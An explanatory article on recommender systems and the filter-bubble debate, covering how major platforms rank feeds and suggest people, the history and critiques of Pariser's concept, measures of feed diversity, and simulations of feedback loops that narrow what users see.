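# Filter bubbles and the glass-ceiling effect in recommender systems

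## How recommender systems decide what and whom people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items or people for a user, usually by predicting what the user will respond to. Elaine Rich built an early one in 1979, a program called Grundy that asked readers a few questions, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to match. Later systems ask far fewer questions and work from records of what people click, watch, buy and skip. They order the posts on Facebook, the videos on YouTube and the people LinkedIn suggests as contacts.

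Recommenders come in three main kinds. An item recommender suggests films, music or products. An algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by predicted response (the older alternative, a chronological feed, shows posts from followed accounts, newest first). A people recommender suggests accounts to befriend or follow. A bad film suggestion wastes someone's evening, but the order of posts in a feed also affects how large an audience each author gets. Accepting a friend suggestion changes the network itself, which changes the posts that can appear in the feed the next day.

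### One recommendation from start to finish

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in the few hundred milliseconds after a member opens the LinkedIn app.

Software first gathers candidate posts from several sources, some by the member's connections and some by people the member has never met. LinkedIn has 1.2 billion members, and no model could carefully score all their posts at every visit, so this first selection has to be quick and rough. About 500 posts typically remain. A post removed at this stage cannot appear, however well it would have scored later.

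A ranking model then estimates, for each surviving post, the probability that the member will linger on it, like it, comment on it or share it. The model relies mainly on up to 1,000 of the posts that LinkedIn most recently showed the member, each paired with what the member did in response. The post's current popularity and how often the member has interacted with its author also matter. When the engineers removed the popularity figures, the model became noticeably worse at predicting who would linger, because a member's history doesn't show how other people are responding to a new post.

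Next, a formula turns the separate probabilities into one number:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each w is a weight that sets how much the company counts that action. The software sorts the posts by score, applies some final rules and shows the list. X, formerly Twitter, uses the same kind of sum in the feed code it released in May 2026, with negative weights for actions such as blocking an author or reporting a post.

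The weights a company gives to likes, replies and reports can change the order of posts even when a member's tastes stay the same. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A friend's holiday photograph has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A quarrelsome post about a local election has a 10% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.50. The election post ranks first, although the member is only half as likely to like it. If a reply counts 2 instead, the photograph scores 0.22 and the election post 0.10, so the photograph ranks first. X's description of its code gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

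The LinkedIn member reads one post to the end, likes another and scrolls past the rest. LinkedIn uses these responses as training data. It updates its ranking models every day on the newest interactions, so tomorrow's predictions will depend partly on what today's ranking showed people. This cycle, in which recommendations shape behaviour and the behaviour then trains the next recommendations, is called a feedback loop. X's help page *Our approach to recommendations* presents the loop as a benefit, saying that recommendations improve the more a person engages.

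LinkedIn's training examples, however, are impressions, meaning posts that a member was in a position to see. The model therefore has no data on whether the member would have liked a post that never passed the first round of selection. It can still predict this from other people's responses, which is one of the field's oldest methods.

### Learning from other people's choices

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from the choices of people who have agreed with that person before. It needs no information about what the items are. Here are three users and five films, with +1 for a film the user liked and −1 for one the user disliked:

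| Film | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space film | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Heist film | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Romance | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Western | ? | +1 | −1 |
| Musical | ? | −1 | +1 |

Ana has seen neither the western nor the musical. A simple measure of how alike two users are is the number of films they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the number both have rated. Ana and Ben agree on all three, so their similarity is 1. Ana and Chloe agree on two and disagree on one, so theirs is 1/3. Ana's predicted rating is the average of Ben's and Chloe's ratings, weighted by their similarity to her. This gives (1 × 1 + 1/3 × −1) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.5 for the western and −0.5 for the musical, so the system suggests the western.

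Suppose Ana watches it and likes it. She has now agreed with Ben four times out of four. She has agreed with Chloe twice and disagreed twice, so their similarity drops to zero and Chloe's opinions no longer count for Ana. The predicted rating for the musical falls from −0.5 to −1, even though Ana hasn't watched a musical.

That may not have been a mistake, since Ana did like the western and Ben may be an excellent guide to her taste. But the calculation would be the same if she would have enjoyed the musical just as much, and the table can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Much of the dispute over recommender systems stems from this difficulty at a much larger scale.

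When a system recommends news stories rather than films, selective exposure, which is people's preference for content that agrees with them, also plays a part. If a reader clicks mostly on articles from one political side, collaborative filtering matches them with readers who do the same and recommends more of what those readers clicked, without any data about anyone's politics. Some of the resulting one-sidedness was already present in the clicks, and it is harder to measure how much the software adds.

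Large platforms still use the principle from the Ana and Ben example, but they no longer keep a literal table. They give each user and each item a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust the numbers until each user's embedding is close to those of the items they respond to. X finds posts from unfamiliar accounts this way. One network turns the user's history into an embedding, another turns each post into one, and the software picks the posts whose embeddings best match the user's.

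### Suggesting people

People recommenders start from an even simpler assumption, that two people with friends in common probably know each other or would get on. In an example network of five people and five ties, Dana is friends with Eli and Farah. Eli and Farah are both friends with Goran, and Farah is also friends with Hana.

Dana has no tie to Goran or Hana, so the recommender could suggest either. Goran shares two friends with Dana (Eli and Farah) and Hana shares only one (Farah), so a friend-of-friend recommender ranks Goran first. If Dana accepts, Goran's degree (number of ties) rises from two to three, while Hana's stays at one.

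When the same rule is applied to everybody, Goran's best suggestion is Dana, Eli's is Farah, and Farah's is Eli. If the screen has room for only one suggestion each, nobody sees Hana, only because she began with a single friend. In a network of five, she would be suggested soon enough, once the others had all befriended one another, but on a platform with a billion members there is nearly always somebody better connected to suggest.

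The rule also reproduces patterns in existing ties. Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like them, whether because they enjoy each other's company or because schools, jobs and neighbourhoods bring them together. If Dana's friends mostly resemble Dana, and their friends mostly resemble them, then Goran probably resembles Dana too. A program that counts shared friends will therefore tend to suggest people of the same age, class or ethnicity as the user, even though it has no data field for any of these.

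Suggestions of this kind often appear in the feed itself. Hertel and colleagues note that LinkedIn mixes suggested connections in with posts, and the code that X released in May 2026 includes a component for suggesting accounts to follow. The division between feeds and people recommenders is therefore less clear in practice, since users can see both in the same scroll.

### How the large feeds rank posts in 2026

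Facebook uses two systems to choose the posts in a user's feed. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, covers the system that handles posts from friends, pages and groups the user has chosen. A lightweight model cuts these to roughly 500, and heavier models predict how the user will respond to each, including how likely the user is to scroll straight past. The system then orders the posts by a relevance score, while trying to avoid long runs of the same type of post. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* covers the system that handles suggested posts, including those from pages and groups the user does not follow. That system also predicts how likely the user is to join a group, share a post privately or take a screenshot of it.

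X starts from a larger pool of roughly 500 million posts a day, according to its *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*. The software draws candidates from followed accounts and the rest of the site, removes duplicates, old posts and muted authors, and predicts 15 kinds of action for each remaining post. It then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. X also reports that it has replaced every hand-written feature in the ranking with one network that uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

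Outsiders may not learn much from such a release. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that several experts think the published code reveals little because the data behind the AI remain unclear. That seems right, though the code does show that the network predicts replies. What the network has learned about who replies to what is in the training data and the numbers set during training.

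Both platforms still offer a chronological feed, but on X the algorithmic feed is the default and users have to switch manually. A chronological feed removes the algorithmic ranking, so it is the natural baseline for comparison with an algorithmic feed. It still isn't a neutral sample of the world, because people choose whom to follow, and homophily and selective exposure affect that choice.

Recommender systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to different degrees. X adapted the design of Grok-1, a language model by xAI, for its ranking network, which outputs probabilities of actions. YouTube went further at the candidate stage. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini that generates short codes for the videos a user is likely to watch next. Part of the training gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together, so the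 system still uses collaborative filtering. YouTube retrains the model continuously on new viewing data and uses it in production to find candidates. In October 2025, using it for the final ranking was still future work.

YouTube reports that 95% of the recommendations shown by its new model covered 2.6 times as many different long videos as under the older system, and 13 times as many different short ones. This is a large shift toward obscure videos. But the counts combine all users, so they could be the same even if each viewer were recommended only a narrow range of videos.

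LinkedIn tried ranking posts directly with a language model but abandoned the approach. The engineers described each post in words, asked the model "Will the member click on this post?" and measured the probability that it would answer yes. Hertel and colleagues report that the model never beat the existing system with live users. Each post took hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that such models process), compared with two in the system LinkedIn adopted, and the model made poor use of numbers such as a count of likes. It did well with posts from strangers but badly with posts from a member's own network, because the strength of a relationship is hard to describe in a prompt.

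Meta has applied language models to those relationships. *ConnectionMind* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video recommender in which a language model traces paths from a user through friends, groups and followed pages to a video. The system raised viewing time by 0.43% in live tests. The researchers also found that much of what people engage with is linked to their social surroundings, and that a few particular friends, pages or groups account for most of the overlap for any one user. If this holds widely, people's social ties shape what they watch, and the people recommender and the feed are parts of one process.

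A second Meta system lets users say what they want. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, start from the complaint that standard feeds infer preferences from clicks and viewing time and leave people no way to state them. With their system a user can type or speak a request such as "fewer political reels". A language model scores candidate posts against the request, and the software drops the worst matches and blends the rest into the usual ranking:

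final score = α × match with the request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the request counts. Meta tested this on live traffic and reports better relevance and happier users. Unless α is 1, predicted behaviour still counts too. The companies' publications suggest that, across all these platforms, language models have changed how the software makes predictions more than what it predicts.

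The companies judge the results mainly by engagement. LinkedIn's current ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, with the largest gains among the most active members and no significant change among new ones. Figures like these are good evidence that the systems do what their builders intend, but they don't show whether recommenders narrow what a person sees (a "filter bubble") or make some groups less visible, so that those groups become rarer towards the top of the ranking (the "glass-ceiling effect").

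## What the filter bubble is and where the idea came from

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser named the worry that personalization narrows what people see. The idea of personalized news was by then more than fifteen years old, and the best-known early account of it was enthusiastic.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, described the newspaper now known as the Daily Me. A software agent would read every newspaper and news wire, follow every broadcast and put together a summary for one reader, "in an edition of one". Negroponte didn't expect anyone to want this all the time. In another mood, the same reader would want what he called the Daily Us, with a crossword, a funny column and advertisements. Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet includes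 the Daily Me passage and an extract that describes a knob for turning personalization up or down, like the volume on a radio.

Negroponte also considered where the filtering would happen. A publisher could filter stories before sending them out, or *The New York Times* could broadcast five thousand stories and a device in the reader's home could pick a few. He expected both, according to another Elon University extract. The large feeds of 2026 mostly filter on the company's side.

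*Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997), first presented in 1996, describes how the internet could divide its users into groups that share little, a result it calls "cyberbalkanization". People's attention is limited, however many others they can reach online. Many of their contacts used to be people who lived nearby. When they can choose contacts by taste instead, the people they choose may be less varied than the people in a village.

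In their model each person has one speciality and a limited number of contacts. A knowledge profile, P, lists how much the person knows about each topic, directly or through contacts. The similarity of two people, i and j, is the cosine of the angle between their profiles:

similarity = (Pᵢ · Pⱼ) ÷ (‖Pᵢ‖ × ‖Pⱼ‖)

Similarity is 1 when two people have the same mix of knowledge and 0 when they have no topic in common. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson borrow Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker. Suppose the three live in one village and talk only to one another. Each has the profile (1, 1, 1), one unit each of meat, beer and bread, so any two of them have a similarity of 1. Then the internet arrives, and each swaps both neighbours for two distant colleagues in the same trade. The baker's profile becomes (0, 0, 3) and the brewer's (0, 3, 0), so their similarity is 0. In the paper's own example,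 with twelve people of three types, average similarity falls from 0.77 to 0.27. The remaining similarity comes entirely from the 18 of 66 possible pairs in which both people are the same type.

Even a mild preference for similar people has some of this effect, as long as people's tastes are narrower than what their neighbourhood offers. If their tastes are broader, the same technology mixes people more, so Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did not treat balkanization as inevitable. They recognised that software might narrow people's tastes as well as serve them, until a wine lover cares only for fine burgundies. They also wrote that people could be subject to filtering "with or without their foreknowledge and consent", an idea that later became central to Pariser's argument.

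The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this a worry about democracy in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that citizens in a democracy need to come across subjects and opinions they did not look for, and to have some experiences in common, and that a perfected Daily Me would threaten both. In a critical account of this history, *It's Not the Technology, Stupid* (2019), the media scholar Axel Bruns says that Sunstein read the bitter dispute over the 2000 US presidential election as an early sign of the trouble. In *Republic.com*, citizens still do most of the filtering themselves.

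Pariser shifted the responsibility to companies. His book opens in the spring of 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. He asked two friends, both educated, white, left-leaning women from the American Northeast, to search for "BP". One got news, including links about the spill. The other got information for investors, and her first page had nothing about the spill except an advertisement from BP.

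In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, Pariser writes that personalized filters are prediction engines that together create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He grants that people have always picked media to suit their interests, but he thinks three things are new. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers who share a frame of reference. The bubble is invisible, because Google doesn't tell users who it takes them to be, so they can easily mistake their results for neutral ones. And people don't choose to enter the bubble the way they choose to turn on Fox News or pick up the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, knowing roughly what slant to expect.

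The claim that each person is alone looks the weakest of these. Under collaborative filtering, Ana's recommendations overlap heavily with Ben's, though she doesn't know that Ben exists. A reviewer for the magazine Reason, who had cut back on Facebook partly out of irritation at its guesses, responded differently to the lack of choice. The reviewer faulted the company for not letting users personalize for themselves, rather than for personalizing too much. In effect, the complaint was that Facebook had left out Negroponte's knob.

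The BP story is weak evidence. It involves two people and one search, with no unpersonalized result for comparison, so location or timing might explain the difference. Bruns reviews three larger studies of Google Search and Google News, conducted in the United States and Germany around 2018. Different users got very similar results, and in 5–10% of cases they got identical results in the same order. Results differed substantially only between users in different countries or with browsers in different languages. These studies can't show what Google did in 2010, but by 2018 its search engine was a poor example of the filter bubble Pariser had used it to introduce.

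### Pariser's argument in four premises

A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's website covers most of the argument in a few lines. Filters feed people news that confirms their beliefs, past interests determine what they meet next, and this leaves less room for the chance encounters that feed democratic debate. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

1. Personalization narrows what people see.
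2. It does so beyond what they would choose for themselves.
3. Narrower exposure changes what they believe.
4. Those changes damage public life.

The conclusion depends on all four. For instance, if personalization narrows feeds only as far as people would have narrowed them themselves, the software is saving them effort and the worry is about their tastes.

To find out whether personalization narrows what people see, a researcher can compare one person's recommendations with an unpersonalized selection from the same pool at the same moment. A cheaper method uses bots that pose as users with particular interests. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* that bots have more rigid habits than people do, so this method can greatly overstate how much extreme content a platform recommends. Showing that two people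 get different results, as Pariser did, doesn't test whether personalization narrows what they see.

It is harder to establish whether the narrowing goes beyond people's own choices, because that requires knowing what they would otherwise have chosen. Records from an ordinary feed can't settle this because of the feedback loop. Besides using the chronological feed, researchers can get a baseline by offering people an unranked selection and recording what they pick. But clicks aren't the same as preferences. A reader might click on eight celebrity stories for every two about foreign affairs, yet say she would like an even split. A feed with 80% celebrity stories would match her clicks but be narrower than the feed she would ask for. Whether that feed goes beyond her own choices depends on which baseline is used, and more data about her clicks won't decide between them.

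Pariser claims that personalization amounts to "invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas". Testing this requires an experiment that changes what randomly selected people see and then asks them what they think, rather than inferring their opinions from their behaviour. Stray and colleagues caution that an average effect near zero can hide large effects on a few people, and that some effects may build up only over years of repeated exposure. A short experiment that finds no average effect is therefore good evidence against a large, quick influence on most people, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of influence.

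The step to public life is the most difficult to test. Effects on individuals need not add up to an effect on a society, and nobody can assign whole societies at random to different feeds, so researchers have to compare groups or periods. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, cites one such comparison by Boxell and colleagues (2017), who found that polarization in the United States between 1996 and 2016 grew more among the groups least likely to use the internet. This is evidence against the view that the internet caused most of the change, but it isn't decisive, because people who rarely go online still watch television and hear politicians, both of which may have changed in response to online audiences.

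### Selective exposure, echo chambers and rabbit holes

Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Worry About Filter Bubbles?*, distinguish self-selected personalization, in which people choose what they see, from pre-selected personalization, in which algorithms choose for them. Selective exposure is a form of the first, and the filter bubble is a form of the second. Both can produce identical feeds, so the feed alone is not enough to tell which one produced it.

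Echo chambers differ from both because they depend on trust. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes them from epistemic bubbles, which are networks that leave out relevant voices, perhaps by accident ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). His example is a person whose online friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person will hear everything about new opera and ballet, nothing about rap, and possibly nothing about the country's slide into fascism, even though nobody in the network has lied. Members of a bubble may also grow too confident, because agreement is weak evidence when they chose each other for it. For example, a fan of the Paleo diet who assembles a circle of other Paleo fans learns nothing from the fact that they all agree.

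Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and in which membership requires agreement with some core beliefs, including beliefs that support this difference in trust. Members may hear outside voices clearly but have reasons to distrust them. Nguyen draws on work by Jamieson and Cappella (2008) on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who gave listeners counter-arguments as well as reasons to think that anyone who disagreed was dishonest. Exposure to the missing arguments can break an epistemic bubble, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen members' distrust, because they had already heard that outsiders would talk this way.

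Nguyen treats filter bubbles as the epistemic bubbles that technology creates. The two concepts don't match exactly, because an epistemic bubble has to leave out something relevant, but a feed can narrow from ten kinds of cat video to two without depriving anyone of knowledge they need.

In arguments about recommenders, a "rabbit hole" usually means a path along which each item leads to a more extreme or more specialized one. Stray and colleagues trace the phrase to *Alice in Wonderland*, or in some uses *The Matrix*, and date it as a metaphor for independent online investigations to at least the mid-1990s. Because the term describes direction, a person who starts with one newspaper and ends with thirty conspiracy channels has gone down a rabbit hole even though the number of sources rose. A rabbit hole can also exist without a recommender. Stray and colleagues give the example of "educational"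 material that extremist organizations use for recruitment, which doesn't adapt to the student.

The distinctions blur in some cases. Take a woman who follows forty accounts, all on one side of politics, and reads them in a chronological feed. Her feed is extremely narrow, but she built it by hand, so it is selective exposure, and probably also an epistemic bubble, rather than a filter bubble. Now suppose she follows five accounts from the other side and switches to an algorithmic feed. She rarely clicks on the new accounts, so the software predicts little engagement and ranks their posts too low for her to reach. That extra narrowing is a filter bubble, though a small one compared with the narrowing she had done herself. She didn't choose it just by not clicking, because she had chosen to follow those five accounts, and not clicking on a post today is very different from asking never to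 see its author again.

Meta's experimental system accepts requests such as "fewer political reels", which mix the categories in another way. Software narrows what the user sees, but the user knows about it and asked for it. The narrowing is therefore self-selected, with the algorithm as a tool, unless the system also removes things the request didn't cover.

Committed extremists can be in an echo chamber without being in a filter bubble. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) found that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. Bruns concludes that such people aren't in a filter bubble by any definition, and suggests that they monitor their enemies. If so, a more varied feed would show them more of the material they already read with hostility.

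### Is the term too vague to test?

Bruns's more basic objection is that Pariser never properly defined the filter bubble. Researchers therefore had to supply their own definitions, and a study that finds bubbles may be measuring something quite different from a study that finds none. It is also unclear how much people's reading must differ before it counts as a bubble, since people had different interests and read different things long before the internet. Bruns imagines a scale from a balanced diet of information, through specialization, to a dysfunctional disconnection from everyone else. He doesn't say where on the scale a bubble begins, and he finds little agreement among the people who use the term.

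The variety of measures supports his point. Stray and colleagues list one study that measured what people read, using the share of visits to news sites opposed to the user's politics over four weeks, and another that measured what a platform offered them, using the average political slant of YouTube's recommendations. Slant also differs from diversity, since a feed of identical centrist articles has neither.

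Bruns defines echo chambers and filter bubbles in ways that researchers can measure. In his usage, an echo chamber emerges when people choose to connect mainly with one another, for instance by following one another on Twitter, and a filter bubble emerges when they choose to communicate mainly with one another, for instance through comments and mentions. Neither definition involves an algorithm. Both describe groups whose members choose one another, whereas Pariser described individuals in bubbles they had not chosen. If partisans on Twitter often mention their opponents, that is evidence against a filter bubble in Bruns's sense, but it is hardly evidence about whether ranking narrowed anyone's feed.

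Bruns also concludes that filter bubbles barely exist outside unusual groups, and recommends letting the term fade. This conclusion is in tension with the complaint about vagueness, because incompatible definitions would make negative findings as hard to combine as positive ones.

Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022) replied more constructively in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, keeping the term but narrowing it to something measurable. They define the technological filter bubble as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". The decrease can be in any dimension of diversity, such as topic or political viewpoint, and it must result from the choices of those with a stake in the recommendations. The definition covers only the claim that personalization narrows what people see. It doesn't mention harm, isolation or changes of belief, and it leaves the other three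 premises to be tested separately.

By this standard the BP anecdote isn't evidence of a bubble, because a single search can't show a change over time. A drop in the number of topics isn't enough either. Suppose a reader's weekly recommendations drop from 20 topics to 12 during an election campaign, while the same site's unpersonalized front page drops from 20 to 14. The campaign probably accounts for six of the eight lost topics, and personalization for two at most. In a later study, some of the same researchers made broadly similar comparisons. They compared two news sites with different recommenders, and recommendations based on popularity with those based on collaborative filtering.

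The definition has limitations. It misses a feed that is narrow from the first day and stays that way. It also counts a loss in any dimension, so a feed that drops one language is a bubble even if its range of political opinion doubles. And it still sets no threshold, so Bruns's question about where interest ends and a bubble begins remains open. These limitations seem acceptable, since a researcher can report how much diversity fell, and in which dimension, and let readers decide whether the loss is large enough to worry about.

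Despite this definition, researchers still use the term in different ways. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) examined 40 empirical studies and found three meanings. Some studies examine what the algorithm recommends, some what users click on or consume, and some whether users' preferences harden or shift. A study of recommendations bears on Pariser's first premise and a study of preferences is closer to his third, so a positive result in one and a negative result in the other need not conflict. Where preferences harden, Albert and colleagues attribute filter bubbles mainly to the recommender, and selective exposure and echo chambers mainly to the users.

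Stray and colleagues would rather drop the term and study the feedback loop by measuring what people engage with, what they see and what they think, then testing how each affects the next. This approach has the advantage of covering rabbit holes as well as bubbles. But it doesn't settle whether recommendations become less diverse, which depends on what "diverse" means.

### Diversity within a feed and difference between feeds

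One common measure of diversity within a feed is the chance that two stories picked at random from it, with repeats allowed, are on different topics. If p is the share of the feed that each topic takes up, then

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

A feed on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the feed covers more topics more evenly. The difference between two people's feeds can be measured as the share of one feed that would have to change topic to match the other. This share is 0 for feeds with the same mix of topics and 1 for feeds with no topic in common.

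Here are four invented situations for two readers, Ines and Jonas, who see ten stories each:

| Situation | Ines sees | Jonas sees | Diversity within each feed | Difference between feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 8 politics, 2 science | 8 sport, 2 music | 0.32 | 1 |
| Popular mix | 4 politics, 4 sport, 1 science, 1 music | the same | 0.66 | 0 |
| One big story | 10 politics | 10 politics | 0 | 0 |
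| Separate niches | 10 politics | 10 sport | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ines and Jonas start with their own choices, and a recommender then moves both to the popular mix. Each now sees more kinds of story, with the diversity of each feed doubling from 0.32 to 0.66, but the difference between their feeds disappears. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) likewise found in a simulation that recommendations made each user's consumption more varied and made users more alike. Moving readers from the popular mix to separate niches makes each feed less diverse and the feeds more different from each other, which is close to what Pariser feared.

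Whether there is a filter bubble is less clear when both numbers fall. If the recommender moves Ines and Jonas from their own choices to the one big story, each feed becomes as narrow as possible, but the two feeds are now identical. Michiels and colleagues would count this as a filter bubble if the recommender caused it, even though it is the opposite of a unique universe of information for each person. In one of the search studies that Bruns reviews, Google News similarly sent most users to the same four or five prominent outlets, and the researchers worried that it was personalizing too little.

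In a 1997 model by Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, an index of how little groups overlapped rose from 0.49 to 1 as people came to prefer contacts of their own type, while an index of information fragmentation fell from 0.91 to 0.81. Because the two indices moved in opposite directions, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson recommended using several measures.

A diversity score depends as much on the choice of categories as on the formula. Ines's ten political stories have a diversity of zero by topic. If five come from the left and five from the right, applying the same formula to political side gives 0.5, the highest score possible with two sides.

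## Whether a recommender narrows what one person consumes

Pariser's first premise, that personalization narrows what people see, is easiest to test with films, music and shopping. Platforms record what each person picks, the items already have categories, and researchers don't have to judge which side of an argument each item supports. The main suspected cause of narrowing is the feedback loop, and an example with two topics can show how it could narrow a feed.

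### A feedback loop with two topics

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the posts she sees about topic A and 50% of those about topic B, and her tastes never change. The feed starts with 50 posts on each topic. After each round, the recommender gives each topic a share of the next 100 posts equal to its share of the clicks.

In the first round she clicks on 30 posts about A and 25 about B. A got 54.5% of the clicks, so it gets 54.5% of the posts in the next round. A then gets more clicks than B, partly because she likes it slightly better and partly because she sees more posts about it. The software treats both advantages as signs of her taste.

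The drift is easiest to follow in odds, meaning A's share of the feed divided by B's:

next odds = (0.6 ÷ 0.5) × current odds = 1.2 × current odds

The odds start at 1. After ten rounds they are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which makes the feed 86% A. After twenty rounds they are about 38, and the feed is 97% A. The chance that two posts picked at random are on different topics falls from 0.5 to 0.24 and then to 0.05. Over the same twenty rounds, the share of posts she clicks on rises only from 55% to just under 60%. Her own choices don't explain most of this narrowing, since 55% of her clicks went to A when the feed was evenly split.

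Dividing clicks by showings stops the drift. Topic A then scores 0.6 and topic B 0.5, however many posts about each she has seen. If the software divides the feed in proportion to these scores, A's share settles at 54.5%.

The large feeds also predict response rates, but they show the top-scoring posts instead of dividing the feed in proportion. If the software always shows the top-scoring topic, it picks A every time because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and the whole feed is about A from the second round on. The estimate of her taste is now accurate, but the feed is narrower than it was after twenty rounds under the cruder rule.

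Always showing the top-scoring topic can also make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the scores rest on only ten posts about each topic, and she happens to click on four about A and five about B. (She has about a one in six chance of clicking on four or fewer of the ten about A.) The software then shows her only B, the topic she likes less. B's score will probably stay near 0.5, and A's stays at 0.4 because she never sees another post about it.

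Random exploration fills some places in the feed with topics picked at random. With two topics, A and B, and 10% of places random, each topic gets half of those places, so the leading topic gets 95% of the feed and the other gets 5%. If the software wrongly ranks B first, the occasional posts about A would eventually correct the mistake, but the feed would then be 95% A. Exploration keeps the second topic in the feed and improves the software's estimate of the user's taste, but adds little variety.

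| Round | A's share if it follows clicks | If it follows clicks ÷ showings | If the top topic takes all | Top topic with 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 | 55% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| After 5 | 71% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| After 10 | 86% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| After 20 | 97% | 55% | 100% | 95% |

Real feeds have thousands of topics and extra rules, so none of these columns is a forecast. But they show that a feed can narrow a great deal while the user's tastes don't change.

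### What happens with many users, or with changing tastes

The two-topic loop leaves out other people, whose choices also train the system. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user picked one item from a list ranked by a recommender. The users knew their own tastes almost perfectly, but they also favored items higher on the list, giving an item in tenth place about a sixth of the weight it would have had in first.

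When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then recovered. When they retrained after every round, the choices became more alike than they would have been under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, and users didn't benefit from the added similarity. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had moved closest to another user's. In a preliminary trial, the researchers weighted the training data to account for the recommender's influence, an idea similar to dividing an item's clicks by the number of times it was shown. This made users' choices less alike and also served users better.

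Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining leads users to consume a narrower range of items, but their measure doesn't quite support this. They divide the number of items that two users both chose by the number that at least one of them chose, which measures the overlap between people. Each simulated user picks one item per round and never repeats an item, so all users end up with the same number of different items whatever the recommender does. The result is good evidence that retraining can make simulated users' choices more similar, but it doesn't show whether any one user's range of subjects shrank.

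Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, took a single user and let her tastes change. A number, μ, stands for her interest in an item, and the probability that she clicks on it is

P(click) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−μ)

The chance that a user clicks on an item is 50% when μ, the user's interest in it, is 0, and 73% when μ is 1. In the problematic case, each click raises μ by a small step, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same step. With a step of 0.01, a user whose μ is 1 gains an average of 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.0046 per showing, and a user whose μ is −1 loses the same amount on average. Mild interest therefore tends to grow into obsession, and mild dislike into aversion. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions of this kind, interest in any item that the system keeps showing will eventually exceed any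 limit.

The recommender affects how fast this happens. With 100 items, five of them shown at a time, a system that always picked the items that currently interested the user most soon left her with five favourites. Picking at random also pushed her interests towards extremes, but far more slowly. Adding slight noise to the first system sped up the drift, because the noise sometimes brought up an item whose appeal grew even faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

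A steady supply of new items could stop the drift, because no single item then has to be recommended repeatedly. This worked only for systems that tried the new items. The system that always picked current favourites went to extremes however many new items arrived. Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so a user who becomes obsessed with one crime drama becomes no keener on others. That assumption probably makes new items look like a better remedy than they are, since another crime drama adds little variety.

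### Simulations of 2025 and 2026

Later simulations start from real records of what people bought or watched, and some use a language model to play the user. Their results conflict on whether recommenders narrow the range of what one person consumes.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people, sorted into 1,561 categories, to simulate two more years of shopping under several regularly retrained recommenders. The simulations varied how often shoppers followed recommendations, from never to always. When shoppers followed every recommendation instead of none, the average person's purchases were spread more evenly, with inequality between the categories that person bought falling by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. Under most of the recommenders, however, the purchases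 of the whole population became concentrated in fewer categories.

This result is weaker evidence against the filter bubble than it appears, because the measure counts only categories that the shopper has bought from at least once. Someone who buys equally from two categories gets the same score as someone who buys equally from fifty. Also, shoppers who ignored the recommender chose from a list in which 40% of the options came from their own most frequent past purchases, so they had strong habits that a recommender could disrupt. The researchers themselves attribute much of the rise in individual diversity to repeated purchases of a few popular items. One of the systems, LightGCN, recommended only the 20 most popular items.

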